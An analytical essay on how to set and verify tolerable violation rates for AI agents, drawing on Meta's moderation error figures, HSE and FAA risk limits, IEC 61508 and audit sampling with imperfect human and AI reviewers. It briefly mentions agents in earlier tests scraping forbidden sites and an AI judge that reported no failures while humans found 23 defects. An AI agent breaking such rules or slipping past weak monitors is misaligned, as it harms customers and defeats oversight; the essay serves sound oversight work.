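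Even the volume of moderation decisions is harder to compare across platforms than the European Commission claimed in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, but only 169 million appeared in the EU's public database, which should have included all of them. For Facebook, the two counts differed by about 7%.

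### How Meta changed which error it preferred

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it admitted the next month that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. It said its software would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, but that it would rely more on users' reports for milder ones. Meta chose to miss more mild violations in return for fewer wrongful removals, which makes sense wherever a missed violation does little harm.

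Mistakes in the United States soon fell by half, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), and then by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Worldwide precision improved less. The January estimate implied a precision of 80% to 90%, and by mid-2026 precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

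These figures cover different places, but they are compatible if Meta was also removing much less content. Suppose a platform goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 400 removals with 36. Its mistakes have fallen by 76%, but its precision has risen only from 85% to 91%. It is also making 486 fewer correct removals.

Meta's error rate looks lower because the company measures mistakes against all content instead of against removals. For the third quarter of 2025, it announced that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, while acknowledging that about one removal in ten was wrong. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives the company's counts as over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, which together come to more than half a million a day.

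Meta reports that the prevalence of violations remained steady in most categories, although removing less content could have let more of them reach users. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, nudity on Facebook fell from about 0.10% of views to 0.07%, while violent and graphic content rose from about 0.15% to 0.20%. Meta attributes the increase to world events. But SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, objects that Meta had also changed its rules, including those on hate speech, so the figures may not reflect what was happening on its platforms.

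This objection is strong. Once a rule permits an insult, posts containing it no longer count towards prevalence, however many people see them. Meta has also changed how it trains the people who label its samples, and in 2026 it began using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). To find out whether users now see more harmful posts, someone would have to judge samples from before and after the change by the same rules.

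### What carries over to agents

Operators of agents could publish error rates as platforms do, but a regulator would have to define those rates more precisely than the EU's template does. A retailer, for example, would need to specify which actions it counted, who judged them and which version of the rules the judges applied. It should also publish the share of lawful requests that its agent refused.

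Meta's way of launching a new tool would also suit agents. At first the tool only logs what it would have done, and human reviewers check those decisions against current posts. The retailer could let a new agent draft a week's orders and emails without sending any.

Appeals are harder to apply to AI agents because victims may not know that anything has happened. EU law requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post, but a customer whose details an agent sent to the wrong supplier might never find out. Operators would have to find these victims and notify them.

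Responsibility also differs, because the retailer itself breaks the law when its agent sends an unlawful email, whereas a platform that misses a violation has failed to catch a user who broke the rule. The retailer can also leave its hardest decisions to its staff, but a platform has to deal with whatever its users post. The error rates that people tolerate in moderation are therefore a poor guide to how many violations an agent should be allowed.

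Finally, a platform can usually restore a post. Meta's median time for deciding a complaint was under an hour. But the correction sometimes comes too late, which is harmful during an election. In autumn 2026 Meta restricted the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida, and blamed errors in its systems (Wallace, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, 2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, told the company to make its election-related enforcement more consistent and transparent (IANS, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, 2026).

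An agent should be more cautious about actions that nobody can reverse, such as paying a fraudster or filing a form just before the deadline for corrections. In the earlier example of doubtful actions, the agent had to refuse once the chance of illegality exceeded 4.8%. If correcting a violation quickly would reduce its harm from $100 to $5, that threshold would rise to 50%. The higher threshold is justified only if the operator finds the agent's mistakes and corrects them quickly.

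## How safety engineering decides which risks are acceptable

An operator should be more cautious about irreversible harm than about a stray email, so it needs more than one permitted violation rate. Safety engineers have for decades set lower permitted rates for worse failures. They developed their methods for power stations, factories and aircraft, and some do not suit AI agents.

### Tolerable only if reduced

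The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, first drew up its framework for nuclear power, after an inquiry into the Sizewell B power station asked for guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended it to all industries. The framework divides risks into three regions:

- An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue.
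- A tolerable risk is one that people put up with for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity. The operator must assess it properly, review it periodically and keep it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.
- A broadly acceptable risk is so small that regulators do not usually ask for more, although the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

For the risk of death, HSE gives figures for the boundaries.

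| Yearly risk of death to one person | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

The risk limits are guidelines, and the upper ones rarely decide a case because actual risks are usually well below them. Even in construction, only about 1 worker in 21,000 was killed in 1999–2000. A risk below the lower limit can still call for action. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks, which exposed their tenants to a higher risk than the national average for no good reason.

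The limits for individuals also don't account for how many people face a risk. A chemical plant could keep each neighbour's risk below 1 in 10,000, yet a single accident there could still kill hundreds. HSE therefore also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. For the same reason, a de minimis rule for agents needs one limit per victim and another per fault.

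HSE, however, usually expects employers to follow established good practice before it turns to numbers. For example, a guard must cover a machine's moving parts no matter how briefly the machine runs. By the same reasoning, a retailer's agent should check the unsubscribe list even if it sends only a few emails a year.

### How much prevention is enough

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. A mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". The test is deliberately weighted towards safety, because the owner must still take a precaution when the burden only somewhat outweighs the risk.

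HSE has no formula for deciding when a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb. For risks to workers, the cost may be up to three times the benefit. For risks to the public, it may be up to twice the benefit when the risk is low and up to ten times when it is high.

The earlier retailer example shows how much the factor matters. Each violation did $100 of harm, and each round of checks cost $800 a year and halved the remaining violations.

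| Round of checks | Harm it prevents | Cost divided by harm prevented | Violations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,000 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 4 | $500 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 5 | $250 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | $125 | 6.4 | 1.25 |
| 7 | $62.50 | 12.8 | 0.625 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test stops after the third round. A factor of 2 or 3 requires the fourth round, and a factor of 10 requires the sixth. Stopping after the sixth round leaves an eighth as many violations as stopping after the third. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, employers should first subtract their own savings from the cost. If the fifth round also saved the retailer $300 in handling complaints, its net cost would be $500 and its cost-to-benefit ratio would fall to 2.

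British lawyers disagree about whether the disproportion must be gross. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the government commissioned to speed up nuclear projects, found the case law inconsistent. It quoted a Supreme Court judge, Lord Mance, who called the phrase "grossly disproportionate" "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". The taskforce wanted a test of plain proportionality. Ministers instead promised, in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), to define the phrase in legislation.

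For AI agents, there is a good reason to give prevention some extra weight. The operator estimates both the cost of a precaution and the harm it would prevent, and the operator saves money when it overestimates the cost or underestimates the harm.

The taskforce's broader complaint was that ALARP can require ever lower risks for negligible benefit. Its main example is the radiation dose to the public at which nuclear inspectors stop asking for improvements. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) arrived at 0.02 millisieverts a year by dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million by the estimated risk of death from radiation, 5% per sievert. A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about 0.08 millisieverts, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 a year, mostly from natural sources and medicine. The regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because doses in the industry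 had fallen, although estimates of the danger had barely changed.

The comparison with natural radiation is weaker evidence than the taskforce suggests, since people do not choose their background dose and may reasonably object to a company adding to it. The 2006 change is better evidence of a ratchet. A regulator of agents could make the same mistake by lowering the permitted violation rate whenever the average agent improved. It would be better to lower the rate because prevention had become cheaper or because the violations were doing more harm than anyone had thought.

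### Aircraft: a limit for each severity

Aircraft regulators go further than HSE in linking frequency to harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on certifying airliners, sorts failures by their effects. There is no limit on how often a failure may occur if it has no effect on safety. The others have the following approximate limits.

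| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

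The FAA also requires more proof for more severe failures. Manufacturers need not calculate a probability for minor failures, because the FAA assumes that ordinary industry practice keeps them rare enough. For catastrophic failures, a calculation is generally not enough, because its assumptions are too uncertain. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause the catastrophe.

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion by dividing up a larger limit. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators limited accidents caused by systems to one in 10 million hours, assumed that an airliner might have about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, and divided the limit among them. Without that division, a manufacturer could list 100 dangers and claim the full allowance for each.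 Similarly, an operator could claim a full allowance for each kind of violation by an agent if a regulator limited the rate of each kind but not the total.

Even a one-in-a-billion limit is less reassuring for a larger fleet. The FAA also defines an acceptable catastrophic failure in words, as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a failure at the numerical limit has about a 6% chance of ever happening. With 10,000 aircraft, the chance is about 45%, which hardly fits the definition in words. The number of agents can grow much faster than an airline's fleet, which is another reason to pair each rate with a limit on the total, as the law on improper payments does.

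### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. For example, such a system might close a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers using the standard first decide how often they can tolerate an accident and then work out how reliable the protection must be.

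Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure becomes dangerous once in 10 years, and that the tank would then burst unless the valve closed. If the plant can tolerate a burst only once in 20,000 years, the device may fail at most once in every 2,000 times the plant needs it. That requirement puts the device in the third of the standard's four safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed, for protection seldom used | Chance of dangerous failure per hour, for protection in frequent or constant use |
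|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The level rates the protection rather than the plant it protects. This distinction is useful for agents because an operator can often improve a filter more easily than the model behind it. If the retailer's agent drafts 1,000 emails a year to people who have unsubscribed, and the retailer wants no more than five to go out, its filter may miss at most one in 200. But the filter has to fail independently of the agent. If both rely on the same outdated list, the filter will miss every email that the list fails to catch.

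### A severity table for the retailer's agent

The table below applies the same idea to an agent. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

| Severity class | Example | Harm per violation | Chances a year | Permitted rate | Expected violations at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | A supplier's form lacks a required reference | $1 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 a year |
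| Moderate | An offer goes to someone who has unsubscribed | $100 | 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 a year |
| Serious | A customer's private details go to the wrong company | $10,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 years |
| Grave | The agent forges an invoice | Very large | Any | None | None |

In the first three classes, the permitted harm averages a tenth of a cent per chance, because the permitted rate falls as fast as the harm per violation rises. A regulator that thought people minded one large loss more than many small ones would make the rates fall faster. For the grave class, the operator would follow the aircraft rule and ensure that no single error by the agent could complete the act, perhaps by requiring a person to approve every new invoice.

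A single rate for all severity classes would give absurd results. The first three classes contain 350,000 chances a year, so an overall limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow 3.5 violations. An agent that disclosed three customers' private details, doing $30,000 of harm, would pass, while one that sent four incomplete forms, doing $4 of harm, would fail. The risk budget that Kaptein and colleagues proposed has the same weakness if an operator uses one budget for every policy, because it counts the tasks that break a rule, not the damage they do. A separate budget for each severity class would fix this.

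Someone other than the operator should assign the classes, or at least approve them before the agent starts work, because an operator that assigned them would have the same conflict of interest as states that measure their own SNAP errors. As with a de minimis limit, the class should reflect the worst effect that could reasonably follow.

### Faults that have no natural rate

Engineers can estimate how often a relay will fail because relays wear out more or less at random. The failure rate of a thousand relays on a test bench is a fair guide to that of the next thousand. The numerical targets in IEC 61508 rest on calculations of such random hardware failures.

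A systematic fault is a defect in design or training that produces the same violation whenever the same situation arises, so its violation rate depends on how often that situation occurs. Suppose a retailer's agent misreads unsubscribe requests that mix two languages, and one message in 100,000 is such a request. At a million messages a year, the agent makes ten errors. If the retailer then expands into a bilingual country and these requests rise to one message in 1,000, the same software makes 1,000 errors a year at the same volume.

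Duplication helps much less with systematic faults. If two relays each fail independently once in 1,000 uses, both will fail at the same time once in a million uses. If 5% of the failures have a cause that disables both relays, both will fail about once in 20,000 uses. Two copies of the same model are likely to share far more than 5% of their faults, so an operator that uses one copy to check another should not multiply their error rates.

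IEC 61508 controls design faults mainly by specifying how engineers work, with stricter methods required at higher integrity levels. Aircraft regulators do much the same. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, and accepts "development assurance" instead. Engineers write down everything the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, verify that the design meets them, and make sure the system can contain a fault. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous this work has to be.

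Most of the agent violations in the tests described earlier look systematic. Agents that scraped forbidden sites, for example, usually relied on the wrong document. But chance also plays a part, because a model can respond differently to the same request. An agent's violation rate is therefore meaningful, but only for a particular model doing a particular mix of work, whereas a factory can rely on the relay's failure rate for years.

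Development assurance is also less effective for agents, because inspecting a trained model's design reveals much less than inspecting an ordinary program's. An engineer can trace a requirement to the part of an ordinary program that carries it out, but no line of code makes a model respect unsubscribe requests. The last of the FAA's steps transfers best, because engineers can use their usual methods to verify conventional software that limits what the model can do. Where no filter can replace the model's judgement, the operator has to rely on tests and on measuring what the agent does.

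### When the act is already illegal

HSE's numerical boundaries cover only the risk of death, and HSE has said that even these may differ between industries. Its limits for exposure to harmful substances are not probabilities. Many of an agent's violations would be even harder to measure, because they damage rights or trust. If an agent rejects one job applicant in 10,000 because of ethnicity, nobody can measure the harm by averaging it over the other 9,999. HSE accepts that people regard some hazards as morally unacceptable and that comparing costs and benefits tends to miss this.

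The two kinds of number also have different legal effects. British safety law usually requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", so an employer that has taken every reasonably practicable precaution has obeyed the law even if an accident follows. Legislators did not set the acceptable level of risk, and ALARP is a way to determine it. The CAN-SPAM Act, by contrast, forbids sending the email to a customer who has unsubscribed, however expensive it would have been to prevent.

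A severity table therefore cannot make a violation lawful unless legislators or regulators give it that effect, as the FTC did when it protected telemarketers who abandon no more than 3% of answered calls. It can still help an operator decide where to spend money on prevention, and a regulator decide which violations to pursue first. Where the law allows a due diligence defence, a sensible table that the operator followed would also be evidence of reasonable care.

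### Who may accept a risk for other people

The limits of acceptable risk depend on values as well as engineering. HSE used the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, to set its limit for accidents that kill 50 people. Parliament had discussed the reports on the danger there, and ministers had judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. The public sometimes wants stricter controls than accident figures alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, a consultation showed support for licensing adventure activities, though such deaths had been rare.

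The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for the nuclear industry, makes those who create risks responsible for managing them. That responsibility does not entitle them to decide how much risk others should bear. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce argued that the government should define tolerable risk, because doing so means judging how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear activity. In its view, regulators had made that judgement only because ministers had failed to.

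The UK government agreed to act but gave the task to an independent expert panel, which was to report by June 2026. The government left the legal dose limits and HSE's framework unchanged. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, cited an analysis by the Centre for British Progress that found the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

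Critics doubt that the government is a neutral judge. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex accuse it of playing down safety risks and suggest that military needs are part of the reason. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers ask in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) how far the reforms might reduce regulators' independence. The regulators support the changes. In World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), the ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, says that the ONR can be more agile and still "unwavering on safety".

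The taskforce is right that elected politicians should set the limits, since voters can remove them. But ministers who want reactors built by a certain date should not also decide whether a reactor meets those limits. The same division would suit AI agents. Legislators would decide which violations are intolerable, an independent regulator would set tolerable rates for the other classes, and operators would have to show that they met those rates. The EU's AI Act comes closer to the opposite, because it lets the provider of a high-risk system propose its own thresholds.

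The regulator would also have to consult people who gain nothing from the agent. HSE's upper limit on risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. A stranger whose inbox or website the agent disturbs has a stronger claim to a low violation rate than a shopper who chose the agent and gets groceries from it.

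## Checking a violation rate by sampling

A permitted rate is only useful if someone can check whether an operator meets it. Suppose an operator's agents take 10 million actions a month, and the operator claims that at most 1 in 10,000 is a minor violation. That allows 1,000 violations a month. An auditor doesn't have time to read all 10 million actions, so they have to judge the claim from a sample.

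### How many actions to check

The simplest test is to check actions picked at random and accept the claim only if none of them is a violation. If the true violation rate is p, a sample of n actions is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. An auditor who wants at most a 5% chance of passing an agent with that rate needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

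n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. To rule out a rate of 5%, an auditor needs to check 59 actions and find no violations. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 actions, again with no violations. At a minute per action, that is about 500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for three people.

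The sample size depends on the violation rate and very little on the number of actions the agent takes. An operator with a billion actions a month would need about 30,000 checks, while one with 100,000 would have to check about a quarter of them. Sampling therefore burdens small operators most, unless they can combine several months of actions.

The formula works even if violations come in clusters, as long as the auditor picks actions at random from the whole month. A fault that causes 1,000 violations in one afternoon is as likely to turn up in such a sample as 1,000 violations spread across the month. An auditor who looked at only one day's work would probably miss the fault.

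Sampling cannot verify every rate in the severity table for the retailer's agent. Verifying the limit for slight violations, 1 in 1,000, takes about 3,000 clean checks. Verifying the limit for moderate ones, 1 in 100,000, takes about 300,000, but the agent has only 200,000 chances a year to commit them. For serious violations, at 1 in 10 million, the auditor would need 600 years of records. An operator can support a limit that low only with evidence about design, such as tests of an independent filter.

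### Tolerable rates in financial auditing

Financial auditors face the same problem when they check whether a company's staff follow its procedures. In the United States, auditors of public companies use *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The auditor first sets a "tolerable rate", the highest rate of departures from a procedure that would still let the auditor rely on it as planned. The standard suggests 5% or less when the auditor wants strong assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more when other tests will support the sample.

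In the standard's example, an auditor who finds no departures in 60 items may accept that the rate is below 5%. Two or more departures don't support that conclusion, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer departures about 42% of the time. An operator that reported a rate of 3.3% from a sample of 60 would therefore have very little evidence that its true rate was below a 5% limit.

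A skipped procedure does not always cause an error. As the PCAOB points out, a payment with no recorded approval may still be a proper payment. Similarly, an agent that emails a customer without checking the unsubscribe list breaks the law only if that customer had unsubscribed.

This difference can save an auditor a lot of work. If 1 customer in 50 has unsubscribed, and the agent is equally likely to skip checking the unsubscribe list for any customer, then 1 unlawful email in 10,000 corresponds to 1 skipped check in 200. The auditor can rule out that rate by finding no skipped checks in about 600 emails, instead of no unlawful emails in about 30,000. This method misses cases where the agent checks the list but misreads it, so the auditor would also need to test whether the agent reads the list correctly.

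### Who bears the risk of a wrong verdict

A test that allows no violations can fail operators whose true violation rate is tolerable. Factories have long dealt with this problem through acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks n items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than c are defective. A month of an agent's actions could serve as a batch. A sampling plan's operating characteristic curve gives the chance of acceptance at each true violation rate. The table gives points on the curves of three plans for the worked case.

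| True violation rate | Check 30,000, allow none | Check 105,000, allow 5 | Check 30,000, allow 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 57% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 5% | 5% | 97% |
| 1 in 5,000 | under 1% | under 1% | 61% |

The producer's risk is the chance that a good batch fails, and here the operator bears it. Under the first plan, an agent with one-fifth of the permitted violation rate fails 45% of the time. The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad batch passes, and here the regulator and the public bear it. Under the third plan, an agent with twice the permitted rate passes 61% of the time. Only a larger sample, as in the second plan, reduces both risks.

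With 30,000 checks, finding no violations supports the operator's claim, and finding seven or more is good evidence against it. Finding one to six is inconclusive, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. An operator seeking permission to deploy an agent should have to show that the agent's violation rate is below the limit, since the operator can improve the agent or pay for more checks. A regulator seeking to impose a penalty should have to show that the rate is above the limit.

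The main international standard for acceptance sampling is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (third edition, 2026). Its plans use an acceptance quality limit, the highest average share of defects that the buyer considers acceptable. They give batches of acceptable quality a high chance of passing, so they resemble the third column more than the first. Passing such a plan once would not prove that an operator's violation rate was below the limit.

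The standard protects buyers mainly by adjusting inspection as quality changes over time. Inspectors switch to a stricter plan or stop accepting batches by sampling if quality gets worse, and they may take smaller samples or skip inspecting some batches if it stays good. According to Italy's standards body (UNI, 2007), an earlier edition was meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on suppliers through the refusal of batches.

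Inspectors can also set separate acceptance numbers for critical, major and minor defects, according to a guide from the quality-control site QCadvisor. An auditor of agents could likewise use one sample to check several severity classes, allowing a few incomplete supplier forms but no leaked customer details. Finding no leaks in the sample would show only that leaks were not common.

### Looking where violations are likely

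Most violations tend to occur in a small part of an agent's work. In an invented example, agents commit 1,000 violations in a month, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 actions, and 900 of those violations are among 500,000 marketing emails. A simple random sample of 30,000 actions would contain about three violations. The auditor can find far more by sampling the emails more heavily.

| | Marketing emails | Everything else |
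|---|---|---|
| Actions | 500,000 | 9,500,000 |
| Violations | 900 | 100 |
| Actions checked | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations expected in the sample | 36 | 0.1 |
| Violations that each one found represents | 25 | 950 |

The weights in the last row correct for checking marketing emails more often than other actions. The auditor checked 1 marketing email in 25, so each violation found there stands for 25, while each one found elsewhere stands for 950. Without these weights, the estimated violation rate would be 1 in 830. With them, the estimate is right on average and its standard error falls from about 580 violations to about 340. A simple random sample would need about 85,000 checks to match that standard error.

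Pinterest uses a similar method to measure how often users see forbidden content. Dobi and colleagues give each item a chance of selection that rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety software. At the same cost, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In simulations, a worse risk score made the estimates less precise but did not bias them, because the auditor still knew each item's chance of selection. The strongest weighting they tried for the risk score made the range of uncertainty almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did.

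Weighted sampling saves much less effort when the auditor has to rule out violations where nobody expects them. In the example, even if the auditor checked 10,000 of the other 9.5 million actions and found no violations, there could still be 2,800 among them, nearly three times the limit for the whole month. The auditor has to either check many more of these actions or trust that they are safe.

### Stopping early

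An auditor who finds three violations in the first thousand actions has little need to check another 29,000. In sequential testing, the auditor updates the evidence after every action and stops as soon as it is strong enough. ISO (2017) lists a separate standard for sequential testing.

The auditor compares two possible rates, here a bad one of 1 in 10,000 and a good one of 1 in 50,000. Each violation is five times as likely under the bad rate, so it adds ln 5, or about 1.61, to a running score. Each clean action subtracts about 0.00008, the difference between the rates. With a 5% risk of passing an agent at the bad rate and a 5% risk of failing one at the good rate, the agent passes if the score falls to −2.94 and fails if it rises to +2.94.

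An agent with no violations therefore passes after about 37,000 checks, and each violation adds about 20,000 to the number it needs to pass. An agent fails if it has two violations in the first 3,400 checks or three in the first 23,500. A good agent would need somewhat under 60,000 checks on average, and a bad one would need fewer. A plan with a fixed number of checks and the same risks would need about 91,500.

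The auditor has to choose the stopping rule in advance. An operator that repeated the 30,000-action test until it passed would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts, even if its agent's true violation rate was exactly at the limit.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every violation. If a reviewer misses one in five, the test that allows no violations needs 37,500 checks instead of 30,000.

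Human reviewers can miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people separately reviewed 80 of its test conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but only 8 conversations were flagged by both. In 7 of the 8 conversations they disagreed on, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

An AI reviewer can read all 10 million actions, but its false positives may outnumber the violations. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant actions.

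| | Actions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 900 |
| Lawful actions | 9,999,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,900 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct, and the flagged share is eleven times the true violation rate. An operator that published the flagged share would appear to have far more violations than it does.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let r be the share of violations that the reviewer catches, f the share of lawful actions it wrongly flags, and θ the true violation rate. The flagged share, m, is then

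m = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

In the example, m is 0.10899%, and the formula gives the correct rate, 1 in 10,000. But m and f are almost equal, so a tiny error in f makes the answer badly wrong.

| Auditor's figure for f (true value 0.10%) | Estimated violations a month |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | about 2,110 |
| 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 0.11% | about −110 |

A mistake of a hundredth of a percentage point can make an agent exactly at its limit appear to have twice the permitted violation rate, or a negative one. A mistake about r matters much less. If the auditor thought the reviewer caught 80% of violations instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to 1,125.

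Measuring f accurately takes a lot of human work. If people checked how the AI had treated 100,000 lawful actions, over three times as many checks as the simple test needs, the standard error of f would still be about a hundredth of a percentage point. When violations are this rare, the correction can take more human work than doing without the AI.

Impossible answers also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether items that language models recommended existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three human-checked examples for measuring one of the judge's two error rates, and three of the four corrected results were below zero.

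### AI judges with human checks

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine many AI verdicts with a small human-checked sample. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction and calculates a range that reflects the uncertainty in both sets of data. To divide the human checks, the auditor starts with about ten violations and ten lawful actions, then checks more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For very rare violations, nearly all the checks should go to lawful actions, because f affects the estimate much more than r does.

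Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the regulator's question more directly by testing whether a failure rate is below a stated limit. Their test becomes stricter when the human-checked sample is small, which limits the risk of passing a bad system. They also derive a condition for when an AI judge makes the test more powerful than human checks alone. If an agent breaks a rule once in 20,000 actions, half the permitted rate, the AI judge meets this condition only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 1 lawful action in 45,000. The reviewer in the example wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, so it does not meet the condition.

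This calculation is only a rough guide. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be less accurate for rare failures, and their main simulation used a limit of 25%. An AI judge that works well at that level may be of little use for checking a limit of 1 in 10,000.

A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when marking one model's answers but only 0.09 when marking another's. Reusing a judge's error rates across models could even lead to a confident conclusion that the better model is worse. An operator that replaces the model behind its agent therefore has to measure its reviewer's error rates again. Even a reviewer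 with a high score can fail when the violation is very rare, as the one in the worked case does with a score of 0.90.

Fiedler got steadier results by starting with the violation rate in the human-checked sample and adjusting it using the AI's flags. In the worked case, this would reduce the number of human checks by only about 7%, because so few of the flags are right.

Using the flags to choose what people check is more efficient. People could review all 10,900 flagged actions and a random 20,000 of the rest. They would find the 900 violations that the AI caught and, on average, 0.2 of the 100 it missed. Each missed violation they found would count as about 500 in the estimate. The standard error would be about 220 violations, compared with 570 for a simple random sample of the same size. The AI's false positives would waste reviewers' time but would not distort the estimate.

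If an AI reviewer flags nothing, the auditor has nothing to correct. In one batch of 100 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent, the automatic check reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 separate defects. Zhang and colleagues traced this mostly to bad design. In a later set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted possible defects in 125, but its scoring form had no category for errors such as mishandled order confirmations, and the final check ignored its scores. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the agent probably made fewer errors with real customers. Even so, an operator that reports no violations should have to show that its reviewer can find some, for example by planting known violations among the records.

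### From a sample to a bill

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, uses samples to calculate how much doctors and other providers must repay. According to ICD10monitor's *CMS Revises and Details Extrapolation Rules*, auditors typically review about 150 claims and apply the result to about three years of claims. If they found $6,000 of overpayments in 150 claims out of 15,000, they would multiply by 100 and demand $600,000. Wrongly rejecting one $500 claim in the sample would add $50,000 to the bill.

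Because so much money is at stake, Congress restricted extrapolation in 2003. The statute, quoted in *Gentiva Healthcare Corporation v. Sebelius*, allows it only if there is "a sustained or high level of payment error" or if documented attempts to educate the provider have failed. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, later added a check on large repayment demands. AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, reports that the agency must approve any estimate above $500,000 or 25% of the provider's Medicare revenue over the previous year.

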